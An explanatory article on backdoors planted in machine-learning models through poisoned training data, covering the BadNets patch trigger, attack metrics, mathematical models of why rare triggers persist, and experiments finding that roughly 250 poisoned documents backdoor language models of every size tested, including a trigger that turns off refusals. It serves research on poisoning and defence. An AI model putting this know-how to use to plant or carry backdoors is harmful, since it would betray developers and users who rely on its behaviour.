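# Backdoors from poisoned training data and their competition with other learned content

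## What a backdoor is and how training examples compete

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model has learned to show only when its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase in a text or a small mark on a picture. The attacker can choose any behaviour, under the definition in NIST's glossary entry *backdoor poisoning attack*. An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding examples to the model's training data or altering examples already there. Examples used to teach the backdoor are called poisoned, and the rest are called clean.

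According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers described the first poisoning attacks in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters. Backdoors came later, first in image classifiers. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. An attacker who can only poison data has much less power, because the developer still decides how much other data to include and what further training follows, and the poisoned examples have to compete with everything else the model learns.

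Large language models have made this a practical worry because they learn from public text. Anyone can publish a web page, and the AI company Anthropic points out that it might end up in a model's training data.

### How training changes a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. During training, software feeds examples through the network and measures how far each output falls from the desired one. This measure is the loss. The software then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step the other way. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how training examples affect one another, writes the step for a single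 example as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(x, y)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of all weights at step $t$, $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on an example with input $x$ and desired output $y$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so in practice each step uses a small batch of examples. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

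No example has weights of its own. A step taken for one example, $u$, moves weights on which the output for another example, $o$, also depends. For small steps, the change in the loss on $o$ is roughly

$$\Delta \ell_o \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_o \cdot \nabla \ell_u$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $u$ also improves the model's prediction for $o$. If they point in opposite directions, the prediction for $o$ gets worse, and if they are at right angles, it hardly changes. In Ren's analysis, this influence depends mainly on how similarly the network processes the two examples and how far its prediction for $u$ still is from the target. An example that the model already gets right therefore has almost no influence. The model usually predicts a poisoned example poorly at first, so the example's influence starts out large and shrinks as the model learns it.

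A language model goes through several stages of training, all on the same weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as involving billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as more next-word training, on a smaller collection of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Preference training, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning more generally rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and for mathematics or code the reward can come from checking whether the answer is correct.

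Post-training is everything after pretraining. An attacker could try to poison any stage of training, but pretraining offers the most opportunity because developers often use web-scale datasets that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as hard to curate and control.

### The patch in the corner

The classic example of a backdoor is a harmless one from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. An ordinary network trained on these pictures names the digit correctly 99.5% of the time. They copied some of the training pictures, brightened one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one version, they labelled every altered digit as the next digit up, so an altered 3 was labelled 4. They then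 trained the same kind of network on the originals and the copies together.

The resulting network misread more than 99% of patched test pictures as the attacker intended. Its error rate on clean pictures was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained on clean data, so a user who tested it on ordinary digits would have noticed nothing. Gu and colleagues found filters (small pattern detectors) in the network's first layer that seemed to serve only to recognise the patch. NIST's glossary entry for *backdoor pattern* still uses a square of white pixels as its example of a trigger.

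The experiment showed that a network of ordinary design can learn a backdoor alongside its proper task, but it did not test whether the network would still learn the backdoor if poisoned examples were rare. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process for a customer, and in some cases they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn. They also used a lot of poisoned data. They present it as notable that the attack works when backdoored images make up "only 10%" of the data, which would be an enormous share of a modern pretraining set.

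### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers usually report at least two numbers. For a classifier, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target label, and clean accuracy as performance on unmodified inputs. The patched-digit network had an attack success rate of about 99.4% and a clean accuracy of about 99.5%.

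The definitions are slightly different for text, because a prompt has no single correct answer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs in which the model switches, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs in which it does not. Clean accuracy defined this way no longer measures the model's general ability, so a model could lose much of that ability and still have perfect clean accuracy.

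They also report near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model's behaviour stays unchanged when given a string that resembles the trigger but isn't identical to it. This matters because a model that switched to German after any odd-looking string would score perfectly on the other two measures without having learned the attacker's trigger. For digits, the equivalent test would put the patch in the wrong corner.

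All of these numbers measure behaviour. If the attack success rate falls to zero, the backdoor may be gone from the weights, or it may be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights and can return but does not currently affect behaviour.

### Four things that "competition" can mean

Describing poisoned and clean examples as competing for influence over the weights conflates four different processes. Evidence about one can be nearly useless for understanding another.

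**Dilution** means adding clean examples while the number of poisoned ones (the poison count) stays the same, so that their share of the data (the poison fraction) falls. Earlier work on pretraining mostly treated the fraction as the deciding factor. Souly and colleagues cite a study that gave the attacker 0.1% of the data, and they observe that for a large model even this share is an unrealistically large amount of text. If the fraction were the deciding factor, large models would be safer because they train on more data.

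Adding clean examples to a dataset reduces how much a hundred poisoned ones count in the average loss. But training updates the weights one batch at a time, and if the batch size stays the same, a larger dataset just means more batches. A batch that contains a poisoned example pushes the weights about as hard as it would have in a smaller dataset. There are more clean steps between poisoned ones, but these weaken the backdoor only if they undo some of what the poisoned steps did, so I would not treat dilution as a separate effect.

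**Conflict** is one way in which clean steps could undo a poisoned one. Two examples conflict when similar inputs come with different desired outputs, so that a step which lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. This happens constantly in ordinary training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked how the loss changed on each token, or piece of text. They measured interference as

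$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}$$

which is 0 when every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 when gains and losses cancel completely. Early in training, just as overall progress slowed sharply, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. The part of the change that survives cancellation is $1-D$, so it shrank tenfold. None of this involved poison, and an average over all tokens cannot tell us whether one particular rare lesson wins or loses.

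An absence of conflict on average doesn't mean much either. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports on a model trained by reinforcement learning on both mathematics and question answering. The overall gradients for the two subjects stayed nearly at right angles throughout, so by the formula above, neither should have disturbed the other. The model still got worse at mathematics later, and the paper looks for the damage in particular parts of the network that both subjects use.

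How openly a poisoned example conflicts with clean data depends on its label. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the label, from clean-label attacks, in which the label stays correct and the model has no explicit inconsistency to resolve. The digit patch is a dirty-label attack. The dataset contains a patched 3 labeled 4 and a nearly identical plain 3 labeled 3. They differ only in the corner, so a network can match both labels only by using the corner.

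**Attribution** is the question of which feature a network learns to use when several would explain the same examples. Suppose every 3 in the training data had a patch and was labelled 4. The network could learn that the patch means 4, or that the shape of a 3 means 4. Both rules fit the data perfectly, but only the first is the backdoor the attacker intended. Adding plain 3s with the correct label rules out the second, so in this case clean data helps the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a small digit classifier, where correctly labelled digits without the patch made the patch more effective. If the clean digits had only diluted the poisoned examples, they should have made the patch less effective.

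**Overwriting** happens when later training changes weights that an earlier lesson used, and the lesson may then fade or give way to another. A backdoor has persistence if it survives later poison-free training. Souly and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with some overwriting when the attack success rate of their language-switching backdoor slowly declined during clean pretraining after the poison. They also cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, as finding that backdoors are more likely to persist in large models.

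An early test by Gu and colleagues shows how much a backdoor's survival depends on which weights later training changes. They planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of signs carrying the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, got 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had partly survived. But the retraining followed common practice at the time and changed only the last few layers, while the neurons that detected the trigger were in earlier layers. I take this as evidence that reusing other people's networks is dangerous, but as rather weak evidence about whether later training overwrites a backdoor.

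### Why a rare lesson need not vanish

A backdoor can be learned from a handful of examples among millions because most of the others don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to ignore it. Gu and colleagues, whose trigger was a bright spot in the bottom right corner of MNIST pictures, checked that this corner is always dark in clean pictures. No clean picture therefore pairs a bright corner with a correct label, which would counteract the backdoor.

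For a simple network one can see this in the gradient itself. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds up the pixels $x_k$, each multiplied by its own weight $w_k$. The gradient for $w_k$ is then $\delta x_k$, where $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's total. A dark pixel has the value zero, so the gradient for its weight is zero as well. Clean pictures leave the corner weights exactly where the poisoned ones put them, however many clean pictures there are. (Some training methods also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would wear the corner weights down slowly.)

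Poisoned examples may also be more effective than their number suggests because they resemble each other. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, argues that gradients from an unchanging trigger add up across a batch, while gradients from varied clean features partly cancel. As a toy example, suppose each gradient is a push of the same strength. Ten pushes in the same direction add up to ten, while a thousand pushes, each forwards or backwards at random, typically add up to about thirty-two, the square root of a thousand. One percent of the examples would then push about a third as hard as all the others together. Gradients from real clean examples cancel less than random pushes because the examples have a lot in common, which is why the network can learn to read digits.

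The dark-corner argument is also weaker for realistic networks. Gu and colleagues used a convolutional network, whose filters slide over the whole picture, so clean pictures alter the filters that detect the patch. In a language model, a trigger phrase passes through layers that process all other text as well. Clean training can therefore disturb a backdoor even if no clean example contradicts it, and only experiments can show how much. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. This suggests that the disturbance can be small in pretraining.

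## Mathematical models of how a rare trigger gains weight

The dark-corner argument shows which examples move the trigger's weight, and a slightly larger model shows how far they move it. Suppose a model separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by computing

$$f = w\cdot x + v s$$

Here $x$ holds the ordinary features, with weights $w$, and $s$ is a trigger feature with a single weight $v$. The feature $s$ equals the trigger's strength $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and zero on clean ones. If the loss is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the gradient for $v$ is $(f-y)s$, which is zero on clean examples, as in the dark corner example.

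Hold $w$ still for a moment, and let $r$ be the gap between the attacker's label and what the ordinary features alone predict. A training step on one poisoned example, with learning rate $\eta$, closes a share $\eta\alpha^2$ of whatever gap is left. After $n$ such steps the trigger has closed a share

$$1-(1-\eta\alpha^2)^n$$

If each training step on a poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap, a hundred poisoned examples close 63% of the original gap and three hundred close 95%. The formula includes the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data, so the poison fraction doesn't matter in this model.

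Clean data can still affect $v$ indirectly, and one way is through regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. Suppose the developer adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2$ to the average loss and trains until the loss stops falling. If poisoned examples make up a fraction $p$ of the data, the trigger's final effect on the output is

$$\alpha v = \frac{p\alpha^2}{p\alpha^2+\lambda}\,r$$

Without a penalty, the trigger closes the whole gap however small $p$ is, but with one, the result depends on $p$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, ten poisoned examples among 100,000 close half the gap, while the same ten among a million close one eleventh of it. The formula uses $p$ because the penalty is added to the average loss. Adding the same penalty to the total loss would replace $p$ with the count $n$.

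The other indirect effect comes through shared errors, because clean examples train $w$ and $w$ determines $r$. If the ordinary features come to predict the attacker's label on their own, little error remains for the trigger to correct. If clean examples teach the model to associate those features with a different label, the gap between its prediction and the attacker's label widens, and $v$ grows. Clarke and colleagues use a ridge-regression model based on this idea to explain why clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

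*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that real image classifiers learned poisoned images sooner than clean ones. Gradients were also much larger on the poisoned images, especially early in training. This pattern is consistent with a wide gap that closes quickly, but the gradients are averaged over all of a network's weights, so they don't isolate anything like $v$.

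### Where the single weight misleads

One extra layer is enough to break the argument. Let

$$f = a\,(w\cdot x + u s)$$

so that an output weight $a$ multiplies the ordinary features and the trigger alike. A clean example still gives $u$ no gradient. It does give $a$ one, namely $(f-y)(w\cdot x)$, and the trigger's effect on the output is now $a u \alpha$. Clean training can therefore change the backdoor without touching the weight that reads the trigger. It can also change it in either direction: if the clean task calls for a larger $a$, clean examples amplify the backdoor.

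The trigger feature may also not be exactly zero in clean data. Ordinary text contains fragments of most phrases, and photographs vary a little in almost every direction. Suppose $s$ fluctuates from example to example with variance $\tau^2$, in a way that has nothing to do with the label. Any weight on $s$ then adds error to clean predictions, and the fluctuation works like a second penalty:

$$\alpha v = \frac{p\alpha^2}{p\alpha^2+\tau^2+\lambda}\,r$$

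Now the fraction matters even without regularisation. Much of the apparent disagreement between published theorems comes down to whether they assume $\tau=0$.

### Room to memorise

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a result for $\tau=0$ that covers far more than one weight. They assume two roughly balanced classes, a family of classifiers that includes one with no errors on clean data, and a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. The trigger must leave an input's true class unchanged. Their first theorem also assumes that some feature is exactly zero in all clean data, and that the trigger makes this feature non-zero in every input. It further assumes that the trigger leaves the features that clean data use unchanged and never makes any feature positive in one triggered input and negative in another.

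Under these conditions a backdoor succeeds once the number of poisoned examples reaches the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate the attacker tolerates and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee itself fails. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The size of the clean dataset is absent. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned examples can therefore be a vanishing fraction of the data, provided there are enough of them.

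The formula is useless as a forecast. A linear classifier with 784 pixel inputs and no constant term has a VC dimension of 784, so even with a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the formula gives a figure in the thousands before multiplying by an unspecified constant. For a large network, the figure would be vastly higher than the 250 documents reported by Souly and colleagues, and it would rise with model size. The theorem therefore gives a reason why the necessary count might not depend on the amount of clean data, but not why it should stay the same as models grow.

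Their more general result replaces the empty feature with memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the family can assign arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability one. The condition for a backdoor counts only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. If the capacity is at least one, a backdoor exists however much clean data the learner collects. If it is zero, no attack meets their definition of success.

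Linear classifiers illustrate both cases. When clean data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$, because weights in the unused dimensions don't affect clean inputs. When clean data put some probability on every small region of a solid convex shape, and inputs cannot fall outside it, the capacity is zero, because any tilt of the boundary misclassifies a wedge of clean inputs. But capacity can also be positive when clean data cover the whole input space. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, a classifier allowed two more label switches than the task requires can use them to change the label of a single point.

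Because of the phrase "with probability one", zero capacity rules out only backdoors that cause no loss of clean accuracy. A backdoor that caused one clean error in a billion would not count toward capacity, although no developer would notice the error and an attacker could accept it. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, object that the capacity result does not quantify how effective a given attack is.

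Wang and colleagues prove bounds on the poisoned model's error on clean and on triggered inputs for a finite dataset. They assume two classes, a trigger that shifts every poisoned input by the same amount, clean data that thin out steadily with distance from each class's centre, and a loss that changes smoothly enough with the prediction. Under these assumptions, the poison fraction, the trigger and the distribution of clean data together determine the result. They find that when clean data lie within a subspace, an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough to plant the backdoor. This agrees with the formula above, where nothing opposes the trigger if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are both zero.

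### Fixed features and learned features

A neural network builds new features as it trains, and poisoned examples can influence which features it builds. Many theories leave this out by assuming lazy training, an approximation in which the internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into an output.

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) makes this approximation with a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. This kernel compares the gradients of the network's output on the two inputs, much as the gradient product does for two training examples. For certain infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training, and with squared loss, training reduces to linear regression. The paper applies the method to image tasks with two classes. Kernels computed from random initial weights or from the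 infinite-width formula modeled the real network poorly. A kernel computed after the network had trained on clean data did better, which suggests that learned features matter even when the approximation then holds them fixed.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, compare fixed and learned features in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Clean inputs form a Gaussian mixture, meaning two bell-shaped clouds, one per class, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those inputs by a strength $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. Since $\pi$ is a share of one class only, the share of the whole dataset is $p=\pi/2$. The model is a single quadratic neuron:

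$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves a linear classifier, which represents a model with fixed features. A squared feature with a random, frozen direction $u$ gives nearly the same result, because $u$ hardly overlaps the trigger when there are many dimensions. In the feature-learning version, $u$ points along the trigger, after adjusting for the spread of the data, and everything else is trained. The theorems assume Gaussian noise, squared loss, a fixed $u$ and unlimited data. The scaling laws also assume that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

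Clean inputs vary along the trigger direction in this model, so $\tau$ is not zero. Let $A$ be the trigger's strength measured in units of that variation. Putting $p=\pi/2$, $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0$ into the formula above gives the share of the gap that a linear classifier closes:

$$q_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2 + 2}$$

The squared feature responds differently. A strong trigger shifts $\tfrac12(u\cdot x)^2$ by about $A^2/2$, while its variance from the noise is only $\tfrac12$. The same formula then gives

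$$q_{\text{learned}} = \frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4 + 4}$$

These are the fractions in the theorems of Seddik and Seddik, in the limit of rare poison and strong triggers. To keep the backdoor equally effective as $\pi$ falls, the attacker must hold $\pi A^2$ constant with fixed features and $\pi A^4$ constant with learned ones, so the required trigger strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ and $\pi^{-1/4}$, respectively. If the poison becomes 100 times rarer, the trigger must be 10 times stronger with fixed features but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones.

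Attack success follows from $q$ through

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx \Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,q\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $S$ is the distance from each class's centre to the clean boundary, in units of noise. With $S=1.5$, clean accuracy is 93%, and 7% of triggered inputs get the attacker's label without any poisoning. Raising that to 50% with $\pi=1\%$ takes a trigger of about 11.8 units for the linear classifier and 4.1 for the quadratic neuron. With $\pi=0.01\%$ the figures are 118 and 12.9.

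In this limit, the attack success rate has the same ceiling in both models, 98.5% for $S=1.5$. However strong the trigger, noise along the direction that separates the classes causes the attack to fail on a few triggered inputs. Feature learning allows a weaker trigger to reach the ceiling but does not raise it.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. In its regularised linear models, attack success rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. The analysis assumes Gaussian classes, a convex loss, a trigger direction nearly unrelated to the class difference, and input dimensions that grow in proportion to the number of examples. The important difference is that the trigger used at test time stays fixed. In the formula above, the product $\alpha v$ always rises with $\alpha$, but the weight $v$ alone eventually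 falls. For losses that flatten out on easy examples, Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline to strongly marked examples becoming so easy to classify that they supply almost no gradient. They saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on two classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

### What the poison costs in clean accuracy

Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy stays the same to first order in the poison fraction $\pi$, with or without feature learning. Any change is of order $\pi^2$, so poisoning 1% of the data has an effect on the order of one in ten thousand. They conclude that the attack leaves a defender no first-order signal.

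That holds for accuracy averaged over the two classes. In the proof, one class loses accuracy and the other gains the same amount, so these first-order shifts cancel in the average. For $S=1.5$ and $\pi=1\%$, each shift is about 0.3 percentage points. A developer who compared accuracy class by class could find this small shift in this model.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive a similar quadratic rise in clean loss under much more general conditions. If the loss is smooth and clean training has reached a minimum that curves upward in every direction, a small fraction of poisoned data shifts the weights by an amount proportional to that fraction. Because the loss is nearly flat close to the minimum, the clean loss rises only with the square of the fraction. But when they pretrained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage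 grew as a non-integer power of the poison fraction, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They suggest this may be because the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare examples carry much of the signal. These results are a reason for caution in applying theories that assume a smooth loss to language models. However, the experiments measured general damage at higher poison fractions than backdoor studies use and did not test a backdoor, so they don't show whether one would be visible in a language model's clean performance.

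### How far the checks reach

Seddik and Seddik tested the two scaling laws on pairs of classes from three image collections: 3 against 8 in MNIST, pullovers against coats in Fashion-MNIST, and ships against birds in CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2, as predicted. They fitted the neuron to artificial data rather than to the images, estimating each collection's averages and spread and then drawing 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. This confirms the algebra for realistic geometry and finite samples, but it cannot test the Gaussian assumption, because the artificial data satisfy it by construction. The poison fractions, from 1% to 36% of a class, were also too high to count as rare.

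They also report that, at every poison fraction, a neural network needed a weaker trigger when it could learn features than when it trained lazily. On MNIST, with 1% of the source class poisoned and the weakest trigger, attack success was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%. In the theory the two models have equal clean accuracy to first order, so part of the gap in attack success may come from something other than the trigger detector. The synthetic data make a fairer comparison because both models reached 93% clean accuracy. With the strongest trigger and the same 1% of poison, attack success was 70% with feature learning and 33% without.

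Pointing $u$ at the trigger by hand is another idealisation. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ instead, its overlap with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. They estimate that the learned feature dominates once its overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, which is only a tenth when $\pi=0.01\%$. But they trained $u$ with $\pi=10\%$, and it remains open whether training would find the trigger's direction when poison is thousands of times rarer.

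### The fit with language models

Seddik and Seddik present their theory as the counterpart of the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model is nearly constant. The theory is compatible with that finding but does not derive it. It assumes unlimited data, so it includes only the fraction of examples that are poisoned, not their number.

If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while clean data grow twentyfold, $\pi$ falls by a factor of twenty. The trigger would then need to be about 4.5 times stronger with fixed features and 2.1 times stronger with learned ones. Feature learning therefore brings the prediction closer to what Souly and colleagues observed, which was that a constant number sufficed with no increase in trigger strength, but does not fully match it.

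Larger models might close the gap by representing the same phrase more strongly. A phrase is either present in a text or absent, so for a language model $\alpha$ would have to describe the network's internal response to the phrase, which could change with model size. But the theory has no terms for model size, batches or training steps. The simple linear model with $\tau=0$ does produce a constant count, but it ignores shared weights. Neither is yet a theory of backdoors in language models.

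### When one feature starves another

A trigger can also gain less weight if another feature already explains the labels of the examples that contain it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified network, when every example of a class contains one feature and only a fraction contain another, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one.

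The mechanism is easiest to see with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let $m$ be the margin, which is positive when the model favours the correct label and grows with its confidence. The size of the gradient that the example sends back through the output is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once one feature has raised the margin to 5, any other feature in the same example receives about 1/75 of the gradient it would have received at the start.

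Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved in *Gradient Starvation* that strengthening the stronger of two features can reduce a trained model's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves linearly in its weights, two classes, cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, and two features whose learning is weakly coupled. Complete failure to learn the weaker feature is the extreme case of this reduction. In a small demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. Moving the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just divide them, made the network rely on the horizontal position and ignore the vertical.

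The gradient a backdoor trigger receives depends on how the poisoned example is labelled. In a clean-label attack, an image of a 3 with a trigger patch keeps the label 3, so a network that already recognises the shape gets almost no gradient for the patch. Clarke and colleagues also note that a model can fit such examples from their natural features and ignore the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the shape predicts a different label from the one assigned, so the example keeps a large gradient until the network learns another feature that predicts the assigned label, such as the patch.

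## Experiments that vary how many examples are poisoned

The theoretical models differ on whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their fraction of the training data. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues did this in October 2025, at a larger scale than any earlier study of pretraining poisoning.

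### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that a 2022 study recommended for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

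The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They had the models continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

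The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of even the smallest dataset. The table covers the Chinchilla-optimal runs, and its last column comes from Anthropic's published training curves.

| Parameters | Training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Progress through training when gibberish began |
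|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 75% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 45% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 55–60% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 55–60% |

The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor last and had the smallest final rise in perplexity, about 240, even though poison made up the largest share of its data. If dilution were decisive, this model should have learned the backdoor most easily. With 500 poisoned documents, the four curves overlapped so heavily that the model sizes were hard to tell apart.

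The experiments used only three poison counts (100, 250 and 500 documents), so the necessary number could have doubled between the smallest and largest models without showing in the final results. The training curves give a finer measurement because a run with 500 poisoned documents passes through every smaller number. When the curves are plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen so far, those for 250 and 500 nearly coincide, although the runs with 250 had seen twice as much clean text at each point. The curves began to climb steeply after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and somewhat later in the smallest. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended at about the point where the climb would have started.

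### Separating model size from data size

In the main comparison, larger models also trained on more text. Larger models might learn a backdoor from fewer examples while the extra clean text weakens it, and the two effects could cancel. The runs with half and double the usual data avoid this problem by keeping the model the same. Perplexity in these runs began to climb after similar numbers of poisoned documents, but the amount of clean text varied only fourfold.

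Earlier work had found some signs that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of certain texts. The error rate of a 3-billion-parameter model was more than double that of a 770-million-parameter one. But in another experiment, which aimed to degrade general performance, an 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

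In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. Because the dataset did not grow with the model, they could isolate the effect of model size, which Souly and colleagues could not.

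Larger models more readily learned to give harmful answers and to express a political bias, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The third poison was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code. Its trend was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). In one series, Gemma-2, larger models were less susceptible to the other two poisons. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend is significant from the second pass onward, but this is not strong evidence because it depends on dropping the one contrary series after seeing the results. The poison fractions, 0.5% to 2%, were also hundreds or thousands of times higher than those in the pretraining runs.

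Larger models may therefore be easier to backdoor, but this has not been established. Souly and colleagues reason that if extra clean data weakens the attack even slightly, greater model size must be offsetting that effect. The effect of clean data is easier to measure in fine-tuning, where researchers can vary the amount of clean data widely while keeping the model the same.

### Fine-tuning one model on more clean data

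Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed them. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32, and they repeated each setting five times. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate for a given poison count. They summarised the results with a fitted formula,

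$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count. Solving it for a success rate of 50% gives about 17 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 20 when $n$ is 100,000. The poison fraction falls by a factor of more than 80 between the two. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the weak dependence on $n$ is clear.

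The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues also included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, but always exactly as many as there were poisoned examples. The clean examples most similar to the poison therefore never outnumbered it. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data barely dilutes a backdoor, but it doesn't test what happens when closely related clean data becomes much more common than the poison.

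Their tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, had a similar result. As with Llama, they trained it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and they separately trained it to answer in German after a trigger. For the German backdoor, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three. Because of the cost, they ran only one or two tests for each number of poisoned examples at the largest size. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not determine why, since OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method.

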